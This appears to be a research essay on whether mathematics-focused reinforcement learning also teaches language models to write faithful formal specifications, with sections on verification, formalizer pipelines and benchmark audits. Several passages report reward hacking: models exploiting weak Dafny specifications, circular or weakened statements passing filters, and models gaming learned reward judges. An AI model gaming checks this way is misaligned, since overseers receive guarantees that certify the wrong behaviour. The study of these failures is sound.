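# Does training AI on mathematics also teach it to write specifications?

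## Proofs, specifications and the worry that one outpaces the other

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a system, such as a program or circuit, does what someone requires of it, with a machine checking the proof. A test tries a program on some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input that the requirement mentions. Verification needs both a specification, which formally states what the system must satisfy, and a proof that the system satisfies it.

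AI developers train language models heavily on mathematics because a program can score the result, either by comparing the final answer with a known one or by checking a proof. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Models have meanwhile become much better at proving. Whether the same training makes them better at writing specifications is a separate question, because no program can confirm that a specification matches what its author meant. Some researchers hope to use proofs to keep powerful AI systems within bounds, and for them the answer affects where research money should go.

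### What the checkers check

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, is a program in which a person or a model writes definitions, a claim and a proof in a formal language. The claim without its proof is called a formal statement, and looking for a proof of a given formal statement is called proof search. The assistant's core, called the kernel, checks that every step of the proof follows by the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step does not.

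A program verifier such as Dafny, or Verus for Rust code, checks annotated code. The programmer writes a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for each valid input. The programmer also supplies hints, such as a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop. The verifier translates the code and annotations into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. If the solver proves them, the program meets its specification on every valid input.

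Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who has worked on both verification and testing, explains why this arrangement suits language models. Proofs and loop hints are hard for people to invent but easy for machines to check, so nobody has to trust the model that proposed them. A bad proposal only wastes time. But the checker takes the specification as given, including both the formal statement and the definitions beneath it, and Donaldson warns that it cannot catch a mistake in either.

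### A binary search with four wrong specifications

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that illustrates the possible mistakes. The task, in plain English, is to take a sorted array of integers and an integer k, and return the leftmost position at which k occurs, counting from zero, or −1 if k does not occur.

A correct precondition says that the array has the stated length and that no element is larger than the one after it. A correct postcondition says that either the result is −1 and k appears nowhere in the array, or the result is the first position that holds k. Agarwal and colleagues give four specifications, each with one error, and a test case that exposes each error.

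| Wrong specification | Test case that exposes it | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition demands a strictly increasing array | It rejects 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, a valid input with repeats | Incomplete precondition |
| The precondition checks only the array's length | It accepts 3, 2, 3, which is unsorted | Unsound precondition |
| The postcondition demands a position that holds k | With k = 24 in the first array, it rejects the correct answer, −1 | Incomplete postcondition |
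| The postcondition accepts any position that holds k | With k = 20 in the first array, it accepts position 3, though the leftmost is 1 | Unsound postcondition |

The terms in the last column compare *A*, the set of input–output pairs that the informal description allows, with *F*, the set that the formal specification accepts. The specification is sound if *F* ⊆ *A*, meaning it accepts nothing the description rules out. It is complete if *A* ⊆ *F*, meaning it accepts everything the description allows. It is faithful if it is both sound and complete, so that *F* = *A*. For a precondition, the same definitions apply to the sets of valid inputs.

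Of the four faults, incomplete preconditions and unsound postconditions are the two that can leave a user with a valid proof and a wrong program. Under the fourth specification, a verifier will certify a program that returns position 3. Under the third, no program can pass, because nothing satisfies the postcondition when k is absent. For preconditions, excluding valid inputs is the more dangerous fault. If the precondition requires a strictly increasing array, a program that returns any matching position will pass, since such an array holds k at most once, but the proof will not cover the array with three 20s. If the precondition allows unsorted arrays, a correct binary search will fail to verify, because it relies on the order.

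Autoformalization means using a machine to turn informal text into formal language, and a formalizer is a model trained mainly to do this. The binary-search text is about as short and clear as such texts get, yet all four mistakes are still possible.

### Where the worry comes from

The worry that proving will outrun specification combines a proposal for making AI safe with an idea about technological risk called differential technological development. In his 2002 essay *Existential Risks*, Bostrom urged societies to promote defensive technologies and delay dangerous ones, for example by developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors before biological weapons. He considered developments broadly neutral for security if they help attack and defence equally. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a tool for research funders and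 regulators to identify which changes in the relative timing of inventions could lower a particular risk. The tool is useful only if people can foresee a technology's effects and change when it arrives, and funding doesn't change the timing of a technology that would have arrived just as soon without it.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. The guarantee does not cover any harm that the specification leaves out.

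Dalrymple and colleagues treat specification as routine for automatic controllers, such as a robot that must avoid collisions, but as increasingly difficult for systems that act in open-ended settings, such as a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts outside the conversation, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable proxy for harm may work well in ordinary circumstances but stop matching actual harm once a capable system optimises for it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

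The differential-acceleration worry, in its strongest form, is that ordinary commercial training improves proof search but leaves specification writing behind. Proofs can be checked automatically and reliably, so this training improves proof search even if nobody involved cares about safety, but there is no such check for specifications. Proofs then become easy to produce in large numbers, people cannot review the statements being proved at the same pace, and faulty guarantees accumulate. A stronger system that searches for any program satisfying a loose specification is also more likely to find one that exploits the looseness. The same training makes AI systems more capable in general, which increases the need for guarantees. A funder who accepts this argument should leave proving to the market and pay for specification skill.

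The argument's weak point is its second step. If specification skill improves along with proving skill, the case for separate funding is much weaker.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has already made a decision of this general kind in its Safeguarded AI programme, which pursues the guaranteed-safe approach. The agency dropped a competition for a dedicated machine-learning team because Dalrymple, then the programme's director, expected many of the capabilities it needed to arrive soon "by default", as he explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Ammann, the current director, set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), which reports that £18 million once meant for fine-tuning models went to tooling instead. Some of that tooling is meant to help people write and audit specifications, because, as proof search scales up,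 trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

This only partly supports the worry. The tooling budget also pays for theory and infrastructure, and Dalrymple did not say that he expected only proving capabilities. A funder could believe that models will soon write excellent specifications and still pay for audit tools, because someone has to confirm that the specifications match what people want. The ARIA documents are also not independent of the 2024 proposal, which Dalrymple and Ammann both helped write.

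### Is specification the scarce part?

Agarwal and colleagues argue that as agents get better at code and proofs, the bottleneck moves to translating informal intent into specifications. They found models failing to specify problems for which the same models could write correct code. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that writing a precise specification often takes more effort than verifying the program.

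The best-known verification projects do not bear that out. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, had 8,700 lines of C code as of 2009, and Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. According to Donaldson, CompCert, a verified compiler, has 42,000 lines, of which about 6,000 are the compiler itself, 4,000 define what the programming languages involved mean, and 32,000 are proof. A compiler's specification rests largely on those definitions, and CompCert has eight lines of proof for each line of them. Yang and colleagues needed several person-weeks to write and review specifications for 164 short programming problems, far less than the 20 person-years spent proving seL4 correct.

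Their claim is more convincing as a forecast. If a machine writes the 32,000 lines of proof, people still have to get the 4,000 lines of definitions right. Donaldson also cites a study of large verification projects suggesting that proof length grows with the square of the statement's size. If so, automated proving would save the most labour in the projects with the most to specify.

*Specifications Don't Exist*, by the formal verification company Galois, makes a different complaint. Developers rarely have a formal specification, but they have plenty of informal ones, scattered over design documents, slide decks and tests. For an old system, the only specification may be its current behavior. Keles agrees that most software lacks a formal specification, though he makes an exception for algorithms, data structures, protocols and safety-critical systems.

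On this account, specification involves two jobs: deciding what the system should do and expressing that decision in logic. Mathematics training might well help with the second. It is much harder to see how it could provide what the first requires, because the missing facts are in the heads of users and owners. The benchmarks of Agarwal and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues both start from a finished problem description, so good results on them would be little evidence of ability at the first job. *Specification Engineering*, a report by the organisers of a Dagstuhl seminar for computer scientists, predicts that software engineers will need a broader skill, the ability to write, maintain and evolve specifications.

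Doubts about the scarcity of specifications date back to at least 1990, when Anthony Hall wrote, in an article that Donaldson quotes, that "the mathematics for specification is easy" and within reach of any practising engineer. Donaldson has found writing specifications harder than that. His group, with experts at Google, tried to state formally which control-flow structures are valid in SPIR-V, an intermediate language for programs that run on graphics processors. They compared their model with the official text, several test suites, a validation tool and the judgement of their industrial partners. Every disagreement revealed a fault in at least one of these, and the work led to a new concept that made the rules much simpler to state. The model itself was small, so Hall may have been right about the mathematics but underestimated the work of writing a specification.

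Dalrymple and colleagues are themselves among the doubters. They expect progress in AI to make specification easier, because models can suggest specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates differ. They also list valuable targets with simple requirements, such as a computer that provably admits nobody without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Donaldson's current project concerns another such target, the software that runs language models for users. A model's next token, roughly the next piece of a word, is a well-defined mathematical function of the model's weights and the preceding text, so the specification is clear, and the hard part is proving that heavily optimised code computes that function.

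Proofs may also still be scarce for ordinary software. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* charts models up to April 2026 and puts the gap between passing tests and passing proofs at 75% or more. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* identifies another obstacle, which is that verification tools each cover part of a real system and do not fit together. Both points make it less certain that specification is what holds verification back today, though neither rules out a future shortage of specifications.

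### Three kinds of mathematics training

Whether a model learns to write specifications as a by-product of training on mathematics depends on what produces that skill. The narrowest case is a prover model, a language model trained mainly to write machine-checked proofs. It reads many formal statements but is rewarded for its proofs, so it could get better at writing statements only by absorbing what it reads or by practising the formal language.

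In training on informal mathematics with checked answers, the model reads a problem and reasons about it in ordinary language, then gives an answer that a program can compare with the known one. This gives it practice in working out what a text asks for, but it may never write any Lean.

Frontier models, the most capable general systems, are trained on both kinds of mathematics, along with code, general text and human feedback. ARIA was referring to these models when it expected progress by default. Donaldson was also referring to them when he judged, from work with Claude Opus 4.5, that formal proof took a sharp step forward in late 2025.

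Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a system closer to the narrow case, one that is given only mathematics and computer science and interacts only with a theorem prover. They count its lack of knowledge about the wider world as a safety advantage. But that lack would also make it harder for the system to specify harm to people, because doing so requires knowledge of people.

The answer may therefore differ from case to case. A prover model that writes poor specifications is weak evidence about frontier models, whose other training may make up for what the mathematics didn't teach. When a frontier model writes good specifications, it may have learned to do so from code or human feedback, so we can't tell from its score alone how much the mathematics contributed.

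## What mathematics training rewards, and how specification skill could follow

In RLVR, a model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make attempts like the better ones more likely. This procedure repeats thousands of times. It is nearly the same whether the model has to find a number or a proof, but the two versions reward different things.

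### One step with a numerical answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes how this works for the model R1-Zero. Each training step uses 32 questions, and the model writes 16 attempts at each. Each attempt ends with a final answer in a fixed format, so a simple program can check it. R1-Zero also earns credit for putting its reasoning and answer between the right tags. The example below leaves out this credit and scores each attempt 1 or 0.

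The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turns the scores into advantages, which measure how each attempt compares with the others at the same question. For *G* attempts with scores *r*₁, …, *r*_G, the advantage of attempt *i* is

*a*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G),

where std is the standard deviation.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been about 2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight score the same, none has an advantage, and *VeriGate* (2026) points out that the question then provides no learning signal. *VERPO* (2026) uses a variant of the formula that does not divide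 by the standard deviation, which would make the advantages in the first example 0.75 and −0.25.

For each attempt, the algorithm then divides the attempt's probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that wrote it. It changes the weights to raise this ratio for attempts with positive advantages and lower it for the rest. To keep the changes small, it stops rewarding further movement once the ratio is far enough from 1 in the intended direction, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the algorithm reinforces a wrong step in a successful attempt as much as the step that solved the problem.

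### The same step with a Lean proof

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train a prover model. Each training step samples 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 theorems. A proof scores 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise. If two of eight proofs were accepted, the advantages would again be 1.73 for each accepted proof and −0.58 for each rejected one.

The prompt, however, now contains a formal statement. The model has to complete a piece of Lean code that gives the informal problem as a comment, states the theorem formally and ends in `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. One example, from the 1992 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to show that if integers 1 < *p* < *q* < *r* are such that (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1)(*r* − 1) divides *pqr* − 1, then (*p*, *q*, *r*) is either (2, 4, 8) or (3, 5, 15). In the published samples, the model repeats the formal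 statement at the top of its answer, which only requires copying it from the prompt.

Suppose whoever wrote the formal statement had made a mistake. If they left out *q* < *r*, the statement would be false, because (2, 8, 4) meets the remaining conditions. Every attempt would then score 0 and the model would learn nothing. If they added *r* < *q*, no numbers could meet the conditions and the theorem would hold trivially. Once the model could spot the contradiction every time, all eight attempts would score 1 and it would again learn nothing. If they weakened the conclusion to "*p* is 2 or 3", the theorem would be true but would no longer match the comment, and a successful proof would still earn its full advantage.

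None of these scores depends on whether the statement is faithful. Ren and colleagues kept only challenging problems that their model could already sometimes solve. Such a filter removes false statements but lets the weakened one through. Mistakes like these are a practical concern, since *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports possible mismatches of meaning in some formal statements from published proving benchmarks.

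In training on numerical answers, the informal text is the model's only account of the problem, so a model that overlooks *q* < *r* will usually count too many solutions and lose the reward. In Lean training, the formal statement fixes the task, and a model can ignore the comment without losing reward. Writing a faithful specification requires both careful reading of informal text, which only numerical training rewards of the two, and formal writing, which only Lean training rewards.

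Any gain in specification skill must therefore come through shared weights. The model uses the same weights to write proofs and specifications, so an update that improves its proofs also changes its specifications, for better or worse. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found that reinforcement learning on mathematics disturbed a model's internal representations less than supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions. That makes damage to other skills less likely but does not imply that they improve.

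### Skills that proving and specifying may share

Knowledge of Lean is the most obvious skill that could carry over to writing specifications. A proof that uses a nonexistent library fact or confuses two types scores 0, so training strongly rewards knowing the language. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-32B, a general model, with Goedel-Prover-V2, a prover model built on it. Given the same notes and search results, 0.46% of the general model's proofs compiled, compared with 21% of the prover model's.

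Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to use particular definitions. The smaller version of Ren and colleagues' prover solved 13 competition problems that the much larger version could not, often by using library facts about the sizes of finite sets. A specification about the size of a set may need the same definitions, and its meaning can depend on their details. For example, Lean's standard conversion of a set's size to a natural number gives 0 for an infinite set.

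If knowledge of Lean's syntax and libraries carries over to writing specifications, Lean training should raise the share of a model's statements that compile, especially for models that began with little knowledge of Lean. It should help much less with Dafny or Verus, which have their own syntax and libraries, and numerical training should not produce the gain.

Proofs also require care with edge cases and quantifiers ("for every" and "there exists"). Lean rejects an argument that skips a case. In its sample answer to the Olympiad problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 shows that the quotient of the two expressions can only be 1, 2 or 3, then works through each value. The postcondition for binary search requires similar care because it must cover both absent and repeated elements. If the skill transfers, models should make fewer mistakes about empty inputs, repeats and boundary values. This should hold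 in every formal language, because the logic is the same.

However, writing a specification requires thinking of cases that nobody has mentioned, while a proof only has to cover the cases its statement already includes. Mathematics training should therefore help more when the informal description spells out its edge cases than when it leaves them implicit.

Proof training comes closest to practice in specification when a model writes lemmas. In a Lean proof, the keyword `have` introduces an intermediate claim, which the model must state formally before proving. Ren and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-V3, a general model, to plan a proof in ordinary language and write each step as a `have` claim with the proof left blank. A smaller prover model filled in the blanks. They then trained a new prover to imitate the completed proofs and DeepSeek-V3's informal reasoning. Early in reinforcement learning,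 they also penalised proofs that dropped lemmas from the model's own plan, which improved accuracy on complex theorems.

This gives a model practice in turning an informal idea into a formal claim. But the penalty depends only on whether the planned lemmas appear in the proof, not on whether they mean what the informal plan meant. The search method in *Bourbaki* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2025) goes further by letting a model propose its own lemmas as subgoals and rewarding each one that Lean verifies, as well as the original theorem. Using existing prover models, it solved 26 problems from a university mathematics competition. Yet a lemma can be true but worthless, like the one in a DeepSeek-Prover-V2 sample proof stating that cos(2π/7) equals itself.

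Lemma practice should help most with formal claims that only have to be true and useful to the proof. In program verification, hints about loops are claims of this kind, so models should improve more at writing them than at writing postconditions, which have to match what a person meant. Prover models trained to break proofs into lemmas should also write better statements than those trained without this practice.

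The last candidate is the habit of checking one's own work. R1-Zero's reward depended only on its final answer and format, but its responses grew longer during training and came to include verification, second thoughts and alternative approaches. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's accuracy on a 2024 high-school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the same training. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 also corrects itself in its answer to the Olympiad problem. In the case where the quotient is 3, it uses the wrong equation to rule out *p* = 2, then corrects the mistake and finds (2, 4, 8).

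A model with this habit might test a draft specification on a few small arrays and find that it accepts the wrong position. If this habit explains the advantage, specifications should improve when the model has more room to reason, and the advantage should shrink when it has to answer immediately. Training on numerical answers should also help about as much as training on proofs.

There is some evidence against this route for prover models. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests how well models judge Lean proofs. When judging proofs one at a time, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 13.7%. Models trained to pick the better of two answers also beat the provers, despite having no Lean-specific training. *FormalRewardBench* attributes this to provers learning to produce correct proofs but never to detect errors. The comparison is inconclusive, because Opus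 differs from a small prover in much more than its training on proofs, and judging a proof is a different task from judging a specification. But the results make it unsafe to assume that learning to prove also teaches a model to check.

### Reasons to expect little transfer

Writing a specification starts with an instruction in ordinary language, and heavy specialisation can damage a model's ability to follow instructions. Goedel-Prover-V2 learned from about 1.8 million formal-mathematics examples before its reinforcement learning on Lean. Chung and colleagues found that its accuracy at calling external tools was nearly zero, even when it was told to use them, compared with 89.4% for the general model it came from. Fine-tuning on just 100 Lean examples that used a search tool brought accuracy back up to 83.8% on a test unrelated to Lean, so the skill had been dormant rather than lost. They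 attribute the drop to heavy supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

Informal mathematical ability can suffer as well. *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* (2025) compared a version of Kimina-Prover with the general mathematics model it was built from. The prover did markedly worse on two sets of ordinary problems with numerical answers. The paper points to the reward, which depends only on the formal proof and not on the quality of the informal reasoning before it. This would be a serious loss for specification, because a model that understands the informal text less well is less able to translate it.

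Specialisation does not always do such damage. *OptProver* (2026) gave a prover further training on optimisation problems, after which it solved 49 undergraduate problems, up from 42, with 32 attempts at each. Both tasks involve proving, so this does not show that a model's other skills survive. General training can also supply what mathematics training leaves out. On a test of instruction following, R1-Zero scored 46.6%, while the finished DeepSeek-R1, whose training added general data and human preferences, scored 83.3%. R1-Zero's low score is not evidence of damage, because the model it started from had never had instruction training.

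If specialisation is the main obstacle, prover models should write worse specifications than the general models they came from, and a little direct training should recover much of the loss. Frontier models are trained more broadly, so they should show no such drop.

Another obstacle could be a habit of proving when the task calls for stating or defining something. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Construction-Verification*, built a benchmark of applied mathematics in which a model often has to define a solution before proving that it works. In one example, the model must give a formula for the *x* that minimises ½*x*ᵀ*Ax* − *b*ᵀ*x*, which is *x* = *A*⁻¹*b*, and then prove that it is correct. General reasoning models consistently outperformed specialised provers. Yang, Yuan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on proofs caused "tactical overfitting", meaning skill at individual proof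 steps at the expense of following complex instructions.

The evidence bears on specification only indirectly, because the benchmark supplies the property and the model only has to construct a solution that satisfies it. But if the habit is real, a prover model asked only for a statement should often attempt a proof anyway, or change the statement to one it can prove. Clearer prompts or a few examples might stop this, in which case the habit would be an inconvenience rather than a sign of a missing skill.

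A deeper objection is that nothing in proof training penalises a plausible but wrong statement, as the same benchmark illustrates. Someone could formalise the minimisation problem as the claim that a minimum exists. That claim is true, but a model can prove it from general facts about continuous functions without finding *x*. Yang, Yuan and colleagues report that language models often take this route when the statement allows it. The proof would earn full reward, even though the person who posed the problem wanted a formula.

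This objection seems to hold even though R1-Zero learned to check its work without being directly rewarded for it. Checking led to more correct answers, so training reinforced it indirectly. Training reinforces careful reading in the same way when it rewards correct numerical answers. But when Lean training supplies the statement, being able to write a faithful one brings no reward, even indirectly, so any improvement has to be a side effect of learning other skills. When the model writes its own lemmas, training may even encourage claims that are easy to prove instead of faithful ones.

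Developers cannot easily fill the gap by having another model score the faithfulness of specifications, because the model in training may find ways to exploit the scorer. *DeepSeek-R1* warns of this risk when a learned model assigns the reward. DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer training with them risked such exploitation.

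### Where the predictions differ

Both sides expect Lean training to raise the compile rate, but they disagree about how it affects the share of compiling statements that are faithful. If reading, case analysis and checking carry over, that share should rise. If only syntax carries over, it should stay about the same, and models will produce more statements that are well formed but wrong. A fall would suggest that training had damaged the model's reading of informal text or biased it toward statements that are easy to prove.

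An acceptance rate alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it is the compile rate multiplied by the share of compiling statements that are faithful. Suppose that before training, 40% of a model's statements compile and half of those are faithful, so the acceptance rate is 20%. If training doubles the compile rate to 80% and the faithful share stays at half, the acceptance rate doubles to 40%, even though the model is no better at capturing what a text means.

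The kind of training should matter too. If numerical training and Lean training complement each other, a model trained on both should write more faithful specifications than a model given the same amount of training on only one. If faithfulness has to be rewarded separately, combining the two should mostly improve the model's Lean.

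## How prover training makes and filters formal statements

A prover model can practise only on problems that are already stated in Lean, and there are too few of them. *Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the public collection Lean Workbook held about 140,000 formal statements, while Numina, a collection of ordinary mathematics problems with answers, held 860,000. Developers produce more formal statements by training a formalizer to translate informal problems in bulk. Translating a problem into Lean is a small act of specification, so training a formalizer is the most concrete way that work on proving could teach a model to write specifications. How much it teaches depends on what developers require of the translations.

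### From informal problems to training data

*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) describes how the company trained AlphaProof, a system that, together with a geometry program, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad. DeepMind started with about one million informal problems and fine-tuned Gemini, its general language model, to translate them into Lean. A second network, the solver, searched for a proof or disproof of each formal statement, and Lean checked the result. DeepMind used each verified proof to train the solver, which then moved on to harder problems. The training algorithm was AlphaZero, which DeepMind had earlier used for chess and Go.

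A Nature Asia (2025) press release about the later journal paper gives the number of machine-translated statements as 80 million. If both figures describe the same pipeline, each informal problem had about 80 translations on average. Translations that differ in meaning cannot all be faithful to one problem, but the solver can train on all of them.

AlphaProof can learn from false statements because it also searches for disproofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 would learn nothing from the Olympiad problem with *q* < *r* left out, but AlphaProof could find a disproof and train on it. Solving an altered problem would have earned no marks at the contest itself, where people translated the problems into Lean by hand.

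Lin and colleagues disclose more about their formalizers. They trained two, both from the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, to get statements in different styles. They trained one on pairs of informal and formal statements in Lean Workbook. For the other, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate 230,000 Numina problems and trained on the 170,000 translations that compiled, a selection that didn't check what the translations meant.

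The two formalizers then translated 928,000 problems. Each translation had to compile, and a general language model had to judge that it captured all the assumptions and conditions of the original. Both formalizers produced a valid statement for 760,000 problems, only one did for another 123,000, and neither did for the remaining 5% or so, which gives 1.64 million statements in total.

Over eight rounds of expert iteration, a prover attempted the statements, and Lin and colleagues trained the next prover on all the verified proofs so far. By the end, the provers had proved more than 800,000 statements, about half the total. The rest may be too hard or may be false, and failed attempts don't show which.

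Training the two formalizers was a small part of the computation. It took less than 24 hours on eight GPUs, or under 192 GPU-hours. A single round of proving and retraining on the full collection took about 430 GPU-hours, plus ten hours on 8,000 CPUs to check the proofs.

Zimmer and colleagues describe Kimina-Prover as a 72-billion-parameter model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning. It has its own 7-billion-parameter formalizer. *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that this formalizer also learned by expert iteration, applied to translations instead of proofs.

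Self-play does not use informal problems. According to Zimmer and colleagues' summary of Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), a model called the conjecturer writes new Lean statements just beyond the prover's ability. The conjecturer's training then favours the conjectures that the prover barely managed to prove. This gives the conjecturer plenty of practice in writing formal statements, but because it has no text to be faithful to, it learns to judge difficulty instead.

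### What the filters keep

Two mistakes by Kimina's formalizer, both examples from Yu and colleagues, show how these filters treat errors. In the informal problem, the first *n* terms of a sequence *a*₁, *a*₂, … add up to *S*ₙ, and 2*S*ₙ/*n* + *n* = 2*a*ₙ + 1. The task is to prove that the sequence is arithmetic, meaning that the difference between each term and the next is always the same.

In one translation, the formalizer listed the conclusion among the assumptions. The statement compiles, and a prover can prove it in one step by citing that assumption. In the other, the sum runs from *a*₀ to *a*ₙ₋₁ instead of from *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, which makes the statement false. For example, if *a*₀ = 0, the condition gives *a*₁ = 0, *a*₂ = 1/2 and *a*₃ = 7/6, so the sequence increases by 1/2 and then by 2/3.

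A filter that keeps only the statements a prover can prove will keep the circular translation and discard the false one. A filter that also accepts disproofs can keep both. Neither filter compares the statement with the original text, so selecting for faithfulness requires a separate judge, such as the language model that Lin and colleagues used.

Developers of provers can tolerate a lot of mistranslation. If a formalizer drops the second half of a two-part question, proving the first half still requires valid reasoning and knowledge of Lean's library, so the proof is as good a training example as any other. Circular, contradictory and false statements mainly waste computing time. Developers also want training problems to resemble the ones their prover will face later, but a rough resemblance is enough. They therefore have a strong incentive to produce statements that compile and only a weak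 one to make them faithful.

Developers have more reason to care about the quality of specifications when they train models on software, because a program that satisfies a loose specification may be useless, while a proof of the wrong theorem is still sound. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT thesis, Tan (2026) trained open models to write Dafny programs for given specifications. The models' verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but partly because they exploited weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solutions. Tan then removed the underspecified and exploitable tasks and let the models revise their work after feedback from the verifier, and the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. However, discarding bad specifications does not teach a model to write good ones.

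Developers check more carefully that formal statements keep their original meaning when the statements themselves are the product. *CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,000 Lean problems from textbook exercises in applied mathematics. Its pipeline compares each candidate with its source and rejects those that add assumptions, weaken the conclusion or alter the quantity to be optimised. It also sets aside exercises that depend on textbook material it cannot recover. A translation that is merely easier to prove counts as a failure, but errors can still get through because language models do much of the reviewing.

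### The errors in miniF2F

Even in a standard benchmark, many formal statements can fail to match the original problems. miniF2F contains 488 problems, mostly from school mathematics and competitions, each written in ordinary language and in Lean. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) checked every problem by hand and found that the two versions disagreed in more than half of them. They corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen problems had been impossible to prove because of errors such as missing brackets or the wrong library function. Many others were too easy because the Lean version left out part of the problem, added a helpful assumption or covered only non-negative numbers.

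Other audits also found many errors. *Fyan* (2026) uses 859 statement pairs from miniF2F and ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate problems. Experts labelled at least 150 of the pairs inconsistent, an error rate of at least 17%. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checkers over 13 versions of five benchmarks. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases produced machine-checkable evidence of a fault, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. These counts are not error rates, because many of the versions overlap and some warnings are false alarms.

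The miniF2F audit also allows a rough test of what a provability filter does. Ospanov and colleagues classed 81 of the original Lean statements as excessively simplified. The small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 66 of them, but only 44 after correction. If a training pool held equal numbers of such simplified and corrected statements, keeping only the proved ones would leave three simplified statements for every two corrected ones, making the pool less faithful. But the filter also removes false translations, so its overall effect depends on which mistakes a formalizer tends to make.

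A language-model judge could offset this bias if it were reliable. Ospanov and colleagues tested one on the output of Herald, an earlier formalizer. With 128 attempts at each problem, Herald's accuracy was 97.5% according to the judge and 62.7% according to human experts. For Kimina's formalizer, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%. The judge's and experts' figures are not directly comparable, because the experts looked only at the first translation that compiled. When Kimina's formalizer had a single attempt, its accuracy was 58.6% according to the judge and 88.1% according to the experts. The judge thus made mistakes in both directions, and a pipeline that samples many translations and keeps any that pass will keep the translations the judge wrongly approved.

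The experts' figure of 88.1% also shows that a formalizer built for a prover project can work well. OpenAI's general reasoning model o4-mini scored 46.3% on the same problems, even with compiler feedback. On a corrected version of the benchmark, the gap narrowed, with the formalizer at 79.5% and o4-mini at 51.6%. Ospanov and colleagues suspect that the specialised formalizers had seen some of the original problems in training.

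They also ran the whole process, from informal problem to finished proof, with Kimina's formalizer and a version of Goedel-Prover-V2. Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the original test problems, but the score fell to 49.2% when proofs of excessively simplified problems did not count. On the corrected benchmark, the two figures were 74.2% and 69.7%. The experts had already confirmed that each translation matched the informal text the formalizer was given, so most of the gap on the original benchmark came from faults in the benchmark's informal texts. The paper's abstract reports a larger improvement, from 40% to 70%, but those figures come from different provers.

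### A better formalizer or a better prover?

Yu and colleagues measured how much each component contributes. They built a formalizer, a prover and a benchmark called Gaokao-Formal, which has 488 proof problems from China's university entrance examination. They trained the formalizer in two stages. In the first, which used GRPO, a translation earned one point if it compiled and another if a language model judged its meaning correct, so an unfaithful translation that compiled could earn one of the two points. In the second, they took translations that had passed both checks and trained the formalizer to prefer those a prover could prove.

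The table shows the percentage of Gaokao-Formal problems that each prover proved within 32 attempts. All four are small models with 7 billion parameters each.

| Source of the Lean statements | Goedel-Prover | Kimina-Prover | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Mathesis-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 5.7 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Kimina's formalizer | 8.8 | 11.9 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Mathesis, first stage | 11.2 | 13.9 | 14.9 | 15.6 |
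| Mathesis, both stages | 11.6 | 16.1 | 16.8 | 18.0 |
| Human experts | 10.0 | 12.1 | 15.2 | 13.7 |

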